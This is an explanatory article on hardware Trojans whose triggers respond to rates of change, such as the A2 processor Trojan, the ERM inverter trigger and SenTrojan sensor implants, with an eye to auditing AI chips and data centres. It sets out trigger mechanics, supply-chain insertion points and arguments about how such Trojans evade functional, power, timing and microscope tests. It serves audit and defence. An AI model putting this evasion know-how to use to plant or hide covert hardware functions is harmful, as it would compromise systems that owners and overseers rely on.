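# Hardware Trojans triggered by rate of change, and what they mean for auditing AI chips and data centres

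## What a hardware Trojan is and where one could enter the supply chain

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, hidden and malicious change to a chip or circuit board. Public discussion of the problem began with the US Department of Defense in 2005, according to *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues of how well microscopes can find such changes. The worry arises because most companies that design chips own no factory and send their designs to outside manufacturers, called foundries, often in another country. This is also true of AI accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that run the arithmetic of AI models quickly. A large data centre holds many thousands of them, and its owner did not see any of them being made. Anyone who wants to show that a data centre contains no hidden functions has to account for Trojans that stay inactive until triggered. In some published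 designs, the trigger is a signal changing at a certain speed, whatever its value.

Most Trojans have a trigger, which determines when the Trojan becomes active, and a payload, which does the harm. Until the trigger fires, the Trojan is dormant and the chip behaves as specified.

An attacker could alter a chip that adds two 32-bit numbers so that it gives a wrong sum for one particular pair of numbers and the right sum for every other pair. The circuitry that detects that pair is the trigger, and the circuitry that makes the sum wrong is the payload. There are 2⁶⁴ pairs, about 18 billion billion, so a user will almost certainly never enter the bad one by chance, while the attacker can use it at will. *SenTrojan* (2026), a study of Trojans in sensors, describes the ideal trigger as a condition that normal operation almost never meets.

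Payloads vary more than the adder example suggests. *TrojanLoC* (2025), which looks for Trojans in design code, sorts them into those that change what a chip does, leak information, deny service or degrade performance. Some Trojans have no trigger. Tehranipoor's University of Florida lecture, *Hardware Trojan*, includes an "always on" class, and a change that makes a chip wear out early would belong in it.

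The definition of a hardware Trojan includes intent, which a microscope cannot reveal. A test mode that engineers forgot to document and a planted backdoor may be the same circuit. The wider term "covert function" is therefore useful, because it means any undocumented capability in hardware, regardless of who put it there or why.

### From purchased blocks to the server rack

The designers of an AI accelerator write its logic as code in a specialised language and buy ready-made blocks, such as memory controllers, from other companies. Software tools turn the code into gates and wires, and then into a layout, a file that describes the chip's geometry. The foundry uses the layout to make masks, which work roughly like stencils, and prints the chips on silicon wafers. A packaging plant cuts up the wafers and mounts each chip in a housing, usually beside stacks of memory. An assembler solders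 the packaged chip to a board that also holds its power supply and control chips, then builds the board into a server. Freight companies and distributors carry the server to the data centre, where technicians install it.

Different people can reach the hardware at each stage, and an inspector has something different to compare it with afterwards.

| Stage | Who could alter the hardware | Trusted reference that remains |
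|---|---|---|
| Purchased design blocks | The company that sells the block | The written specification |
| Design | A rogue employee, or whoever controls a design tool | The specification and older versions of the code |
| Layout | The same people, and anyone who can reach the file on its way to the foundry | The design code, if it is honest |
| Manufacture | The foundry, or one employee with access to files or masks | The designer's own copy of the layout |
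| Packaging | The packaging plant, or a supplier of another chip in the package | The layout of each chip and the package drawings |
| Board assembly | The assembler or a parts supplier | The board's design files and parts list |
| Shipping | Carriers, resellers, anyone who intercepts the goods | Factory records of the device as it left |
| Installation and use | Technicians and others with physical access | Factory records, plus any made on arrival |

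A golden reference is a chip, layout or model that engineers trust to be free of Trojans. Tehranipoor points out that no such reference exists for a purchased block. The buyer can use the specification as the reference, but it can hardly list everything the block should not do.

Trojans added after a design is finished are easier to deal with, provided somebody vouches for the design. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) assume that the design is benign when it leaves the design house, and they set aside malicious employees, subverted design tools and bad third-party blocks. Puschner and colleagues make much the same assumption. This is a reasonable way to make the problem tractable, but it limits their results to manufacture and transport.

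How much of this someone can use depends on their place in the supply chain. Tehranipoor reproduces a table of the seven situations in which at least one of three parties (block vendor, chip developer, foundry) is untrustworthy. A company that designs its own accelerator trusts itself but may doubt the other two, while a data centre that buys the same accelerator off the shelf has to doubt all three. The buyer also has less to inspect, usually a data sheet rather than the layout file that the designer can open. *COVERT* (2026), which studies detection from the buyer's position, cites an estimate that about 98% of the microelectronic parts in defence applications are off-the-shelf products.

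Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) rate a malicious designer as a greater threat than a malicious manufacturer. Their white paper for the US standards institute NIST, *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, considers only Trojans inside the chip itself, and they hold that nobody can insert one after packaging. That leaves the designer, the integrator who combines the blocks, and the manufacturer. The paper scores the threat at 10 when all three collude, 8 without the manufacturer and 6 without the designer. The researchers reason that designers know the chip's internals and can pick a very rare trigger, while a manufacturer has to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout, where it is easier to spot.

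The paper makes clear that its numbers are a ranking rather than a measurement. The argument about manufacturers also has an exception, because Dorschel and colleagues study changes that swap one standard logic cell for another without adding anything to the layout. Still, Matthew Hicks of Virginia Tech, who builds experimental Trojans, reaches the same ranking in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, where he says it is much easier for an attacker to insert a Trojan in design code than at the foundry.

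### Three questions an audit may ask

Checking hardware for Trojans involves three questions: whether the design is free of hidden malicious logic, whether the manufactured chip matches the design, and whether anyone changed the device later. A favourable answer to one is almost no evidence about the others, though people often group all three as "checking the hardware".

If a designer hides a Trojan in the layout and the foundry copies the layout perfectly, the chip will contain the Trojan and still match the layout in every comparison. Even if the design contains no Trojan and the foundry is careful, somebody in a warehouse could open the finished server and add a component without altering the existing chips.

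The questions also call for different evidence. To judge whether a design contains a Trojan, an auditor needs the design code, including any purchased blocks, and enough time and skill to understand it. To check manufacture, the auditor needs the layout and some chips to examine, which the examination may destroy. To detect later changes, the auditor needs a record of the device as it left the factory. Without one, the auditor can only compare devices with each other, which fails if someone has altered them all in the same way.

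Rekhi and colleagues treat factory testing as a security-critical stage, even though nobody inserts a Trojan there, because a compromised test house can pass chips that others have altered.

### What can set a Trojan off

The literature describes many triggers, but most belong to a handful of kinds:

- A value trigger fires when an input equals one chosen value, as in the adder.
- A sequence trigger fires after several inputs arrive in the right order. The one in *TroPUF* (2026), a study of Trojans in circuits that give each chip a unique fingerprint, waits for three and starts again if the order breaks.
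- A count trigger fires once some event has happened a set number of times, which may take months of ordinary use.
- A threshold trigger fires when a measured quantity passes a set value.
- A rate trigger fires when a quantity changes, or an event repeats, faster than a set rate.

Triggers can be digital or analog, as *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) notes. Values, sequences and counts are naturally digital. Thresholds and rates can also apply to physical quantities such as temperature or voltage. Tehranipoor's chart of triggers has categories for logic conditions, counters, sensors and outside signals, but none for rates, so a rate trigger would have to be classed under sensors or counters.

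The difference between a threshold and a rate is easiest to see in symbols. Let x(t) be a quantity that varies with time t. A threshold trigger fires when

x(t) > L

for some fixed limit L. A rate trigger fires when

|dx/dt| > R

where dx/dt is the speed at which x changes, and the bars mean that a fall counts as much as a rise. If x is a temperature, L is in degrees and R is in degrees per second.

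Heat detectors in buildings come in both versions. One type sounds when the room reaches a set temperature, say 58 degrees, and the other when the temperature rises unusually fast, say by more than ten degrees a minute. If a room warms from 20 to 30 degrees over ten hours, neither detector sounds. If it warms by the same amount in ten seconds, only the second type sounds, because the temperature is rising fast but is still well below 58. The room passes through the same temperatures both times, so you could not tell the two events apart from a list of temperatures without the times.

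A rate trigger is still a threshold trigger. If we define y(t) = |dx/dt|, the condition becomes y(t) > R, which has the same form as x(t) > L. But y has to be calculated from x, and a record of x alone may not reveal it. The two can also vary separately. If x swings regularly around a middle value m, so that x(t) = m + A sin(2πft), its highest value is m + A at any frequency f, but its greatest rate of change is 2πfA, which doubles when f doubles.

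Events work the same way. Let N(t) be the number of events up to time t. A count trigger fires when N(t) reaches a total K. A rate trigger fires when N(t) − N(t − W) reaches K, meaning that K events have occurred within a time window of length W. Because N(t) never decreases, even slow, ordinary use will eventually reach K and set off a count trigger. The number of events within the window falls when activity slows, so slow use can continue indefinitely without setting off a rate trigger.

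### What has turned up in real products

Researchers built nearly all the Trojans in the technical literature to study them. John Hallman of Siemens EDA, which makes chip-design software, told Semiconductor Engineering some time after mid-2022 that there were no openly documented cases of somebody maliciously implanting an exploitable hardware backdoor. He added that the hardware community is far more tight-lipped than the software community. A dormant Trojan also has no noticeable effect, so the scarcity of public cases is weak evidence that Trojans are rare.

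Hallman's statement no longer holds for circuit boards. In October 2026 the French company Ledger, which makes wallets (small devices that store the keys to cryptocurrency accounts), announced that some of them contained a hardware implant. *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?* (Zetter, 2026) reported thefts of around $102 million from about 315 accounts, all connected to devices from one authorised reseller in Malaysia. A buyer in Germany found implants in two more wallets from a large electronics chain. According to Radar Digital's *Ledger reveals spy chip in tampered physical wallets* (2026), the implant captured the owner's recovery words during set-up, sent them out over the mobile network, and left the wallet's security chip unaltered.

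Physical specimens exist in this case. The hardware specialist Joe Grand took one apart and presented it in *Reverse Engineering a Ledger Nano X Hardware Implant* (2026). It was still disputed in mid-October where the implants had entered the supply chain. Ledger suggested that resellers had bought from illegitimate sources or restocked returned devices. A shop employee had told the German buyer that the wallets were new, and the buyer suspected Ledger's own supply chain. Ledger's competitor Trezor said there was no evidence of compromise in its products, but Grand had found implants in two of them and told the company in August, as Zetter reported in *Trezor Wallets Also Compromised with Implants* (2026).

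The best-documented finds inside chips are covert functions whose purpose is unclear. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues described a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a configurable chip with military uses. Press reports blamed China. Skorobogatov replied in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that the team had never blamed China, and that the maker, Microsemi, had confirmed that the function was a factory test interface. Errata Security (2012) had already guessed that it was a debugging feature, perhaps one that came with a purchased design block. In a reply quoted in Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012), the researchers still objected that one key opened every chip in four product families.

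The access cards that Quarkslab examined in 2024 are harder to explain away. The security company found that a single secret key opened every card built on a chip from Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, and it found these cards in hotels in the US, Europe and India. A second key worked on Fudan's previous generation and on some old cards from the European makers NXP and Infineon. Quarkslab calls this a hardware backdoor, but its findings don't establish who wanted it or why.

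The evidence for other famous cases is much weaker. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had fitted tiny spy chips to Supermicro server boards, and published a sequel in 2021. Apple, Amazon and US agencies rejected the original story, and Supermicro (2021) quoted the National Security Agency as unable to confirm that the incident in the sequel occurred. DCD reported that investigators hired by Supermicro found nothing to support the claims. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, asked why none of the alleged chips had surfaced in public. A 2023 survey, *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans*, nevertheless presents the chips as fact. It also mentions the suspicion that a hidden kill switch disabled a Syrian radar in 2007, but notes that nobody has identified the microprocessor. Documents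 from Edward Snowden led to reports that the US had intercepted network equipment in transit to install backdoors. *Interdiction in Practice* (2019) treats these reports as allegations with unclear technical details.

One such report, about Chinese-made solar inverters, was later checked. In May 2025 Reuters cited two unnamed people who said that US officials had found unexplained communication equipment in some of the inverters. Schneier on Security's *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025) called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo". US national laboratories then inspected about 30 inverters and found two whose communications differed from the documentation, but judged both differences unintentional, pv magazine reported in *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). Thirty is a small sample of the very large number installed,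 and the European Commission still barred its funds from paying for Chinese inverters in May 2026. DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) noted that there was no known case of anyone using one to shut down part of a European grid.

AI accelerators hardly appear in this record, apart from the dispute over alleged hidden controls in Nvidia's chips. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, warn that Trojans in GPUs could corrupt models or extract information from them, but they cite academic work rather than any actual incident. None of the reports above describes a trigger that responds to a rate, and the known examples of such triggers come from research laboratories.

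## Published triggers that respond to rates

The best-tested of these laboratory triggers is in A2, a Trojan that a University of Michigan team put into a processor and had manufactured. Yang, Hicks and colleagues described it in *A2* (2016). The attack assumes that someone at the foundry adds the Trojan to a finished layout, which Matthew Hicks considers harder than hiding one in design code.

A2's trigger monitors a signal inside the processor and fires if the signal switches between 0 and 1 often enough within a short time. Ordinary programs rarely switch that signal, but a program written to set off the trigger can switch it very quickly. When the trigger fires, that program gains full control of the processor.

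The trigger behaves like a leaking bucket. Suppose that each switch adds an amount a, the leak removes ℓ per second, and the trigger fires when the level h reaches H. If the signal switches f times a second, the level changes at a rate of about

dh/dt = af − ℓ

so the bucket fills only if f is greater than ℓ/a. Below that rate the signal can go on switching forever without setting anything off. Above it, the number of switches needed is

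n = H / (a − ℓ/f)

which shrinks as f grows, because less leaks away between one switch and the next. A count trigger has no leak and would need the same number, H/a, at any speed.

Measurements on the manufactured chips support this explanation. One version of the trigger needed an average of 7.4 switches to fire when the signal switched 120 million times a second, and 11.6 at about 11 million times a second. At the lower rate, the trigger did not fire on two of the ten chips. The minimum switching rate needed to fire the trigger also rose as the chips got warmer, because heat makes the leak stronger.

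There is good evidence that A2 works. Yang and colleagues built one version that monitors a single signal and another that requires two, and both worked on all ten chips at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. They describe the chip as the first openly malicious processor to be fabricated.

The evidence that ordinary use would never set off the trigger is weaker. The team ran five benchmark programs at the same six temperatures, and none of them fired it. But the programs came from a suite of 31, and the researchers had already used programs from that suite to find a signal that normal software doesn't disturb. A fairer test would have used software that wasn't involved in choosing the signal.

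The trigger takes up about as much room as one or two standard logic cells. A digital circuit that the team designed to do the same job needed 91 cells. The trigger's power use was too small for the team's instruments to measure, so they estimated it by simulation at 0.5 microwatts for one version and 5.3 nanowatts for the other. The whole processor drew at least 6 milliwatts, more than ten thousand times as much as either version.

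Those simulations deserve some trust because the team checked related ones against real chips. The predicted number of switches was close to the measured number in every case. But one version stayed active for only about a quarter of the predicted time, an error the team could find only by testing a manufactured chip.

Yang and colleagues also argue that A2 would escape the defences known in 2016, but they based this on published descriptions and did not run those defences on their chips. They did not fully show that a foundry employee could carry out the attack, either. They had designed the processor themselves, so they knew which signal was which, while a foundry employee would have to work that out from the layout. They tested part of this step on a version of the circuit without meaningful names, where they found the register bit that the Trojan changes. They expected that a foundry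 employee could do the rest.

Another group has since built a version of A2 into a different processor. Hou, He and colleagues (2018), in *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness*, also included a detector that counts how often selected signals switch within a time window. They showed in simulation that the Trojan worked, then had the chip made in an older manufacturing process.

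### Was the 2025 trigger new?

In *Environmental Rate Manipulation Attacks on Power Grid Security* (September 2025), Achamyeleh, Xiang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, study a solar inverter, the device that converts current from solar panels into the grid's alternating current. Their trigger monitors a temperature sensor and fires when the reading changes by more than 0.1 °C per second, whatever the temperature. They call the method Environmental Rate Manipulation (ERM) and present it as "a fundamentally different strategy".

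This claim depends on how they classify earlier work. They place A2 among the triggers that fire when a voltage or current passes a set value, and they argue that testers can find such triggers by trying the hardware under a wide range of conditions. That describes A2 poorly. Its capacitor does have to charge to a threshold, but it only gets there if the signal switches fast enough. Trying a range of conditions didn't expose A2 either. When the Michigan team ran ordinary programs at six temperatures, the trigger didn't fire.

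Later in the paper, Achamyeleh and colleagues describe A2 more accurately, as a device that builds up charge from repeated switching until it reaches a threshold. Their own trigger, ERM, also builds up, over about five seconds, and then acts at a threshold, so if this makes A2 a threshold trigger, ERM is one too. Hou and colleagues had already described A2 in 2018 as a circuit that detects high-frequency switching.

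Both are better described as rate triggers that measure different things. A2 responds to the number of events in a short period, and ERM to the speed at which a continuous quantity changes. More importantly, A2's events happen inside the processor, while ERM's changes happen outside it. Somebody therefore has to run a program on the chip to set off A2, but can set off ERM without any software if they have some influence over what the sensor reports. The Irvine group also makes this point, and notes that it matters for equipment kept off any network. Restricting who may run programs would be a reasonable precaution against A2 but would not protect against ERM.

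Triggers that respond to the environment also predate 2025. In 2015, Dash, Perkins and Gerdes designed and simulated one that fires when a component reaches a set temperature, in *Remote Activation of Hardware Trojans via a Covert Temperature Channel*. ERM combines an environmental trigger like this one with a rate trigger like that of Yang and colleagues. Neither earlier design did both, so the combination is a real contribution, but a smaller one than the ERM paper claims.

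### How well does ERM hide?

Achamyeleh and colleagues argue that ERM would escape detection by power and timing measurements, microscope inspection, functional testing, and monitoring while the inverter is in use. They tried none of these methods on ERM, and instead rely on some figures for the trigger's size and power and on arguments from the literature about what each method can detect.

The size, 14 square micrometres, is about the area of one standard logic cell and, by the group's reckoning, less than 0.00005% of the chip. It comes from a layout that the group drew in chip-design software and that nobody manufactured. The layout is useful evidence that a circuit this small can be designed, but a manufactured circuit may behave differently from the simulated one, as A2 showed.

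The power figure, less than one nanowatt, is an estimate from a standard formula:

P = ½CV²f

where C is the capacitance that the circuit charges, V is the supply voltage and f is the number of times per second that it does so. Because f is very low in this design, P comes out tiny. However, the formula covers only the energy spent on switching. The trigger also has to watch the sensor continuously, and analog electronics of that sort usually draw some current even when nothing is changing. The paper calls this standing consumption minimal and gives no number for it. The two versions of A2 differed almost a hundredfold in simulated power, so it would be unwise to lean on an estimate that leaves part of the circuit out.

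The group built a large prototype instead of the tiny circuit in the layout. They used an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can configure, for the digital part of the Trojan and ordinary components on a breadboard for the rest, and connected both to a commercial inverter kit from Texas Instruments. A prototype like this can show whether the idea works, but an inspector would easily notice it, so it can't show whether anyone could find the finished version.

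The hardware test of whether the Trojan works ended early because the first run destroyed a driver chip and damaged the inverter so badly that replacing the chip did not fix it. The group could not carry out the other experiments they had planned, and they list this among the paper's limitations. The hardware evidence therefore comes from a single run, which showed that the Trojan can wreck an inverter. The group only simulated what might then happen to a power grid. They do not report how often the trigger fired when it should have or when it shouldn't have.

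False alarms matter because a Trojan that destroys its host by accident will soon attract an investigation. A change of 0.1 °C per second is 6 °C per minute, slower than the 10 °C per minute that would set off the heat detector described earlier. Achamyeleh and colleagues treat this rate as a sign of deliberate manipulation. They may be right, but they offer no measurements of how quickly the temperature at the sensor changes in normal use. They also assume, as they acknowledge, that an attacker could influence the sensor as precisely as an earlier study did with other equipment.

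Of their arguments about detection methods, the one about functional testing is the most persuasive, because a tester who checks the inverter at several steady temperatures is unlikely to set off a trigger that ignores steady temperatures. Their argument about timing is weaker. They write that precise delay measurements require stable conditions, and that ERM stays inactive when conditions are stable. But the Trojan doesn't have to be active for this test, which measures the extra time a signal takes to pass through added circuitry. By the group's own figure, ERM adds 114 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) whether or not it has fired. Their claim that so small a delay could be hidden by the normal differences between chips is more convincing.

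Their main point about microscopes is that inspecting large numbers of chips would be slow and expensive. An auditor with only a few chips to examine, and money to spend on each, could accept this and still expect to find the Trojan.

### SenTrojan's trials

*SenTrojan*, published in November 2026, is based on many more trials. The researchers, at Zhejiang University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, call it the first systematic study of analog Trojans in sensors. They do not cite the Irvine paper, which had described a Trojan connected to a temperature sensor fourteen months earlier. They correctly distinguish their Trojans, which respond to physical signals from outside, from A2, which responds to activity that a program causes inside a chip.

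The study covers two kinds of Trojan. One adds circuitry that checks the incoming signal for features such as frequency, amplitude and duration. The other has no separate trigger. Instead, a small change to the sensor's existing parts causes certain unusual inputs to distort the reading.

Only some of these are rate triggers. The results list 14 combinations of sensor and Trojan, with one microphone model appearing twice, and the sensors measure light, temperature, sound, infrared, pressure or inclination. Ten have added circuitry. Five of those respond to a signal's amplitude and are closer to threshold triggers, while the other five respond to its frequency, which is a rate because it is the number of times the signal repeats per second. Some also require the condition to last for a set time, which, like a rate, cannot be determined from a list of values without times.

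The researchers tried to trigger each Trojan 50 times. Success rates ranged from 82% to 100% overall, and from 94% to 98% for the five Trojans that respond to frequency. The lowest rate, 82%, came from a light sensor whose packaging weakened the incoming signal. A Trojan that scored 100% may still fail sometimes, since one with a true success rate of 94% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 50 times in a row.

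Success is harder to define for the Trojans without a separate trigger. With the inclination sensors, the researchers ran a preliminary test, then counted a later attempt as successful if its result came within 20% of the preliminary one. The success rates by this measure were 98% and 100%, so the effect is repeatable.

They recorded no false triggers. The light sensors ran for 72 hours, the microphones listened to ten hours of recorded sound meant to resemble a household, and the infrared sensors spent four hours at an office doorway while 47 people went through. How much this proves depends on the length of the trial. If false triggers happen at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

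e^(−λT)

which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. By that standard, 72 quiet hours can rule out a false trigger rate much above one a day, and four hours can rule out only rates above one every 80 minutes. Sensors often stay in service for years. The trials make frequent false alarms unlikely but cannot show that a Trojan would stay hidden for the life of the product.

The SenTrojan prototypes could not test concealment, because the researchers attached their circuitry to off-the-shelf sensors on circuit boards. They explain that they wanted to demonstrate the implant's function, not its final form. They built one compact version, for a microphone, but its Trojan measures about 6 by 2 millimetres, which is far too big to hide inside a chip. That is more than 800,000 times the area of the ERM layout, which is small enough to hide but which nobody has made.

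The modified sensors' drift, noise and response time all stayed within 5% of normal. Their power use differed more, by over 13% in one temperature sensor and about 16% in both inclination sensors. The researchers argue that a sensor's power use varies anyway, and that a microphone can draw more than twice as much in a noisy room as in a silent one. This would make the difference hard to notice in daily use. In a laboratory, though, a tester can keep the conditions the same and compare the suspect sensor with a trusted one, as the researchers did to get these figures.

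### Defences for sensors

The same paper considers five defences but presents results only for shielding, comparing how well different materials block the signals. Metal casings block electromagnetic interference, opaque covers block lasers, and foam absorbs sound. Shielding prevents an attacker from reaching the trigger but does not remove the Trojan. It also costs money, and a sensor must stay exposed to what it measures, so a light sensor cannot be sealed behind an opaque cover.

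The remaining four are proposals. One is to record the electromagnetic emissions of many circuits and look for outliers. The researchers think this could detect added circuitry, though with difficulty, because the additions are nearly inactive until the trigger fires. They consider it ineffective against Trojans that only adjust existing parts.

Wider functional tests would expose the sensor to many kinds of signal at different strengths and frequencies. They could set off the simpler triggers, but testing for triggers that need a long or patterned signal would take impractically long. Automation may help somewhat. *PhyFuzz* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that hundreds of studies had found weaknesses in sensors through manual analysis and trial and error, and that the lack of automated methods was holding industry back. Its approach looks for accidental weaknesses. Such a tool might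 also find the second kind of SenTrojan, which is in effect a deliberate weakness of the same type, but this has not been tested.

A tester could also measure impedance, which is how strongly a circuit resists an alternating current, because added parts tend to change it. The tester would need a trusted profile of the same sensor for comparison, and buyers often lack this golden reference. Even with one, the smallest modifications may not show up.

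The last proposal is to monitor sensors in use by comparing them with each other and watching for frequencies that do not belong in the signal. Such a monitor can respond only after an attack has begun. The Irvine group argues that comparing sensors would fail against ERM altogether. Both views can be right because the two Trojans act differently once triggered. SenTrojan falsifies the sensor's reading, so comparison with a second sensor can reveal it. ERM uses the sensor only as a trigger and does its damage elsewhere in the inverter, while the temperature readings remain plausible.

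## Why functional testing can miss a dynamic trigger

A functional test runs an input through a chip and compares the output with the specification. Chip makers already use these tests to find manufacturing defects. The tests will sometimes find Trojans too, but no tester can try every input. The 32-bit adder described earlier is one of the simplest parts of a processor, yet it accepts 2⁶⁴ pairs of numbers. Trying them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years.

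Functional testing is therefore a kind of sampling. Suppose that each test has a probability p of firing the trigger, and that the tests are independent. One test misses with probability 1 − p, and N tests all miss with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them fires the trigger is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a trigger fires only on one particular 32-bit number, a random number has probability p = 2⁻³², or about one in 4.3 billion, of firing it. A billion random tests therefore have only about a 21% chance of firing the trigger. A 95% chance takes roughly 3/p tests, or 13 billion. A machine that runs a billion tests a second would need 13 seconds for that, so 32 bits are too few to hide a trigger from random testing at that speed. For a 64-bit number, the same machine would need more than 1,700 years.

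In real circuits p is hard to calculate because the signals inside a chip depend on each other. *A Practical Test Patterns Generation Technique for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Fang, Li and Li, 2013) gives a small example. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate signals gave an estimate of one event every 129 clock cycles. In simulation the event happened once every 44 cycles, because some of the signals came from the same source. Correcting for this changed the estimate to once every 33 cycles.

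Even when a test fires the trigger, the tester also has to notice the effect. If the payload's effect never reaches an output that somebody compares with the specification, the chip passes. The p in the formula should therefore be the probability that a single test both fires the Trojan and produces a visible error.

More tests help only if p is greater than zero. If none of the tests can create the condition that activates the trigger, then p = 0 and the formula gives zero for every N. For example, a tester could place the fast-rise heat detector from earlier in rooms at 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, switching it on only after it has settled at each temperature. It would stay silent however many rooms were used. If the tester instead warmed one room quickly with the detector switched on, it would sound the first time. The detector is the same in both cases, so p depends on the test method as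 well as the device.

### Making rare events less rare

Testers can raise p by choosing their inputs well. The best-known method comes from *MERO* (2009), in which Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues proposed inputs that push a circuit into unusual internal states. They reasoned that an attacker would build a trigger that fires when several internal signals all take rare values at once.

The method needs a trusted model of the circuit. The researchers simulated 100,000 random inputs and listed every internal point that took one of its two values (its rare value) in no more than 20% of cases. They went through the inputs, beginning with those that produced the most rare values, and changed one bit at a time, keeping a change if it produced more rare values. They stopped once every point on the list had taken its rare value at least N times, where N was 1,000 in most of their experiments.

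Some algebra shows why this should work. If the first point takes its rare value with probability p₁ and has done so N times, there must have been about N/p₁ tests. If the trigger uses q points that are independent of each other, they all coincide in a given test with probability p₁p₂…p_q. The expected number of times that the trigger fires is then

(N/p₁) × p₁p₂…p_q = N × p₂ × … × p_q

The expected number of times a trigger fires grows in proportion to N. If N is 1,000 and every probability is 20%, a trigger with two points should fire about 200 times and one with four points about eight times. The number falls quickly as the trigger uses more points or rarer ones.

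Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method in simulation on eight standard benchmark circuits, with up to 100,000 randomly generated Trojans in each. The table gives the average share of Trojans that each set of tests triggered, and the average share that it both triggered and exposed through a wrong output.

| Tests | Two-point triggers fired | Two-point Trojans exposed | Four-point triggers fired | Four-point Trojans exposed |
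|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tests for manufacturing defects | 75% | 58% | 20% | 13% |
| 100,000 random inputs | 99% | 88% | 89% | 72% |
| MERO | 99% | 94% | 94% | 83% |

The first row covers ordinary factory tests, which engineers design to find defects such as a wire stuck at 0. These tests fired only a fifth of the four-point triggers, so they cannot be relied on to catch Trojans as a by-product.

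MERO's advantage over random inputs is modest by comparison. On two of the eight circuits it fired fewer four-point triggers than random inputs did, though on another it fired 80% of them, compared with 48% for random inputs. Its main benefit is that it needed fewer tests, about 14,500 on average compared with 100,000 for random testing.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers picked trigger points at random from those that met the 20% limit, and an attacker would choose more carefully. The circuits were also tiny, with at most 6,500 internal points, yet generating and evaluating the tests took an average of 13.5 hours per circuit on a computer of the time. Fang and colleagues object that MERO is impractical for large chips because it needs a new simulation for every bit it changes, so they calculate the probabilities instead. Their inputs increased activity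 inside the Trojans by 25% to 46% but did not fully activate any of them. The extra activity may still help someone measuring the chip's power use, and Chakraborty and colleagues recommend MERO for the same purpose.

### Tests that consist of values

Chakraborty and colleagues explicitly excluded analog triggers from the scope of MERO. They did include some digital triggers with memory, namely counters that advance one step whenever a rare condition occurs. In three of the circuits, MERO triggered 93% of the 32-step counters, while random inputs triggered 82%.

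Those are count triggers, so it doesn't matter when the rare conditions occur. A rate trigger such as A2's can lose its progress, so the timing matters too. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage may change for triggers that can return to an earlier state, and suggest adjusting N to compensate. Raising N produces more events but doesn't control how close together they occur.

Coverage of this kind depends only on which values the tester applies. Shuffling the inputs changes which ones follow each other, and running them at half speed halves every rate of change, but neither changes the score. A condition on a signal's history can therefore be true in one run and false in another with the same score.

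Testers cannot try every possible input history. The adder has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, 2¹²⁸ possible sequences of two inputs and 2^(64k) possible sequences of k inputs. Varying the time between inputs adds still more cases.

In one respect, though, a rate trigger is easier to test for than a value trigger. It fires at any rate above its limit R, so a single change that lasts long enough will set off every rate trigger on that quantity whose R is below the rate of the change. The tester doesn't have to guess R, but still has to guess which quantity the trigger monitors. There are many candidates for a trigger inside a processor, but few for one that monitors the temperature of a circuit board.

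### Do temperature tests leave out rates?

Achamyeleh and colleagues write that hardware security testing has a "fundamental blind spot" because engineers evaluate systems at different temperatures but don't analyse how those systems behave when the temperature changes at particular rates.

Industry has standards for testing rates of change. *Environmental testing* (2023), from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets out three ways of changing a product's temperature, including Test Nb, which uses a specified rate. The IEC's standard for chips, *Semiconductor devices* (2003), also has a section on ramp rates. JEDEC, the chip industry's standards body, has its own temperature-cycling test, JESD22-A104.

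The usual rates of temperature change in solder joint tests are above the 0.1 °C per second (6 °C per minute) that sets off the group's own trigger, ERM. NTS's *Solder Joint Reliability Testing*, a guide from a commercial test laboratory, says that engineers who follow the JEDEC standard or a similar one normally change the temperature by 10 to 14 °C per minute. Circuitnet's *A Comparison of Thermal Cycling and Thermal Shock for Evaluating Solder Joint* says that the solder-joint standard, IPC-9701B, allows up to 20 °C per minute.

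| | °C per minute | °C per second |
|---|---|---|
| ERM's limit | 6 | 0.10 |
| Usual ramp in temperature cycling | 10 to 14 | 0.17 to 0.23 |
| Maximum ramp in IPC-9701B | 20 | 0.33 |

The ramps also last long enough for ERM, which needs about five seconds. At 12 °C per minute, a change of 100 degrees takes more than eight minutes.

Such a test could reveal a Trojan only if the device is running at the time and someone checks what it does. Practice varies on whether the device is running. JEDEC's *Power and Temperature Cycling* (2020) requires devices to switch on and off while the temperature rises and falls. In JEDEC's *Power Cycling* (2023), the device's own power use heats it. Texas Instruments told a customer in the support thread *tms320f280025c question about temperature cycle test of the device* that one of its C2000 controllers is powered on during its temperature-cycling test. A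 C2000 chip also controls the inverter that the Irvine group attacked.

A device can be switched on without anyone checking its outputs against the specification. Temperature cycling is meant to find mechanical damage, which occurs when materials that expand by different amounts pull on each other and eventually crack. The 2003 IEC standard therefore provides for measurements before the cycling and after a recovery period. Test Nb is more flexible. *DIN EN 60068-2-14 Nb*, a description of the test by the engineering company EDAG, states that it assesses a product's "resistance and/or function" when conditions change, so a customer can ask for checks during the ramp but doesn't have to.

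The Irvine group's claim is therefore too broad. Industry does expose hardware to fast temperature changes, often with the power on, but to test durability, and the standards don't show that anyone routinely checks for wrong behaviour while the temperature is changing. Even so, these durability tests might catch ERM. If an inverter containing it were running during an ordinary ramp, the trigger should fire, and the payload would damage the hardware badly enough for the final measurements to show it. Nobody has tried this, though a tester could use an existing temperature chamber and would only have to add functional checks during the ramps.

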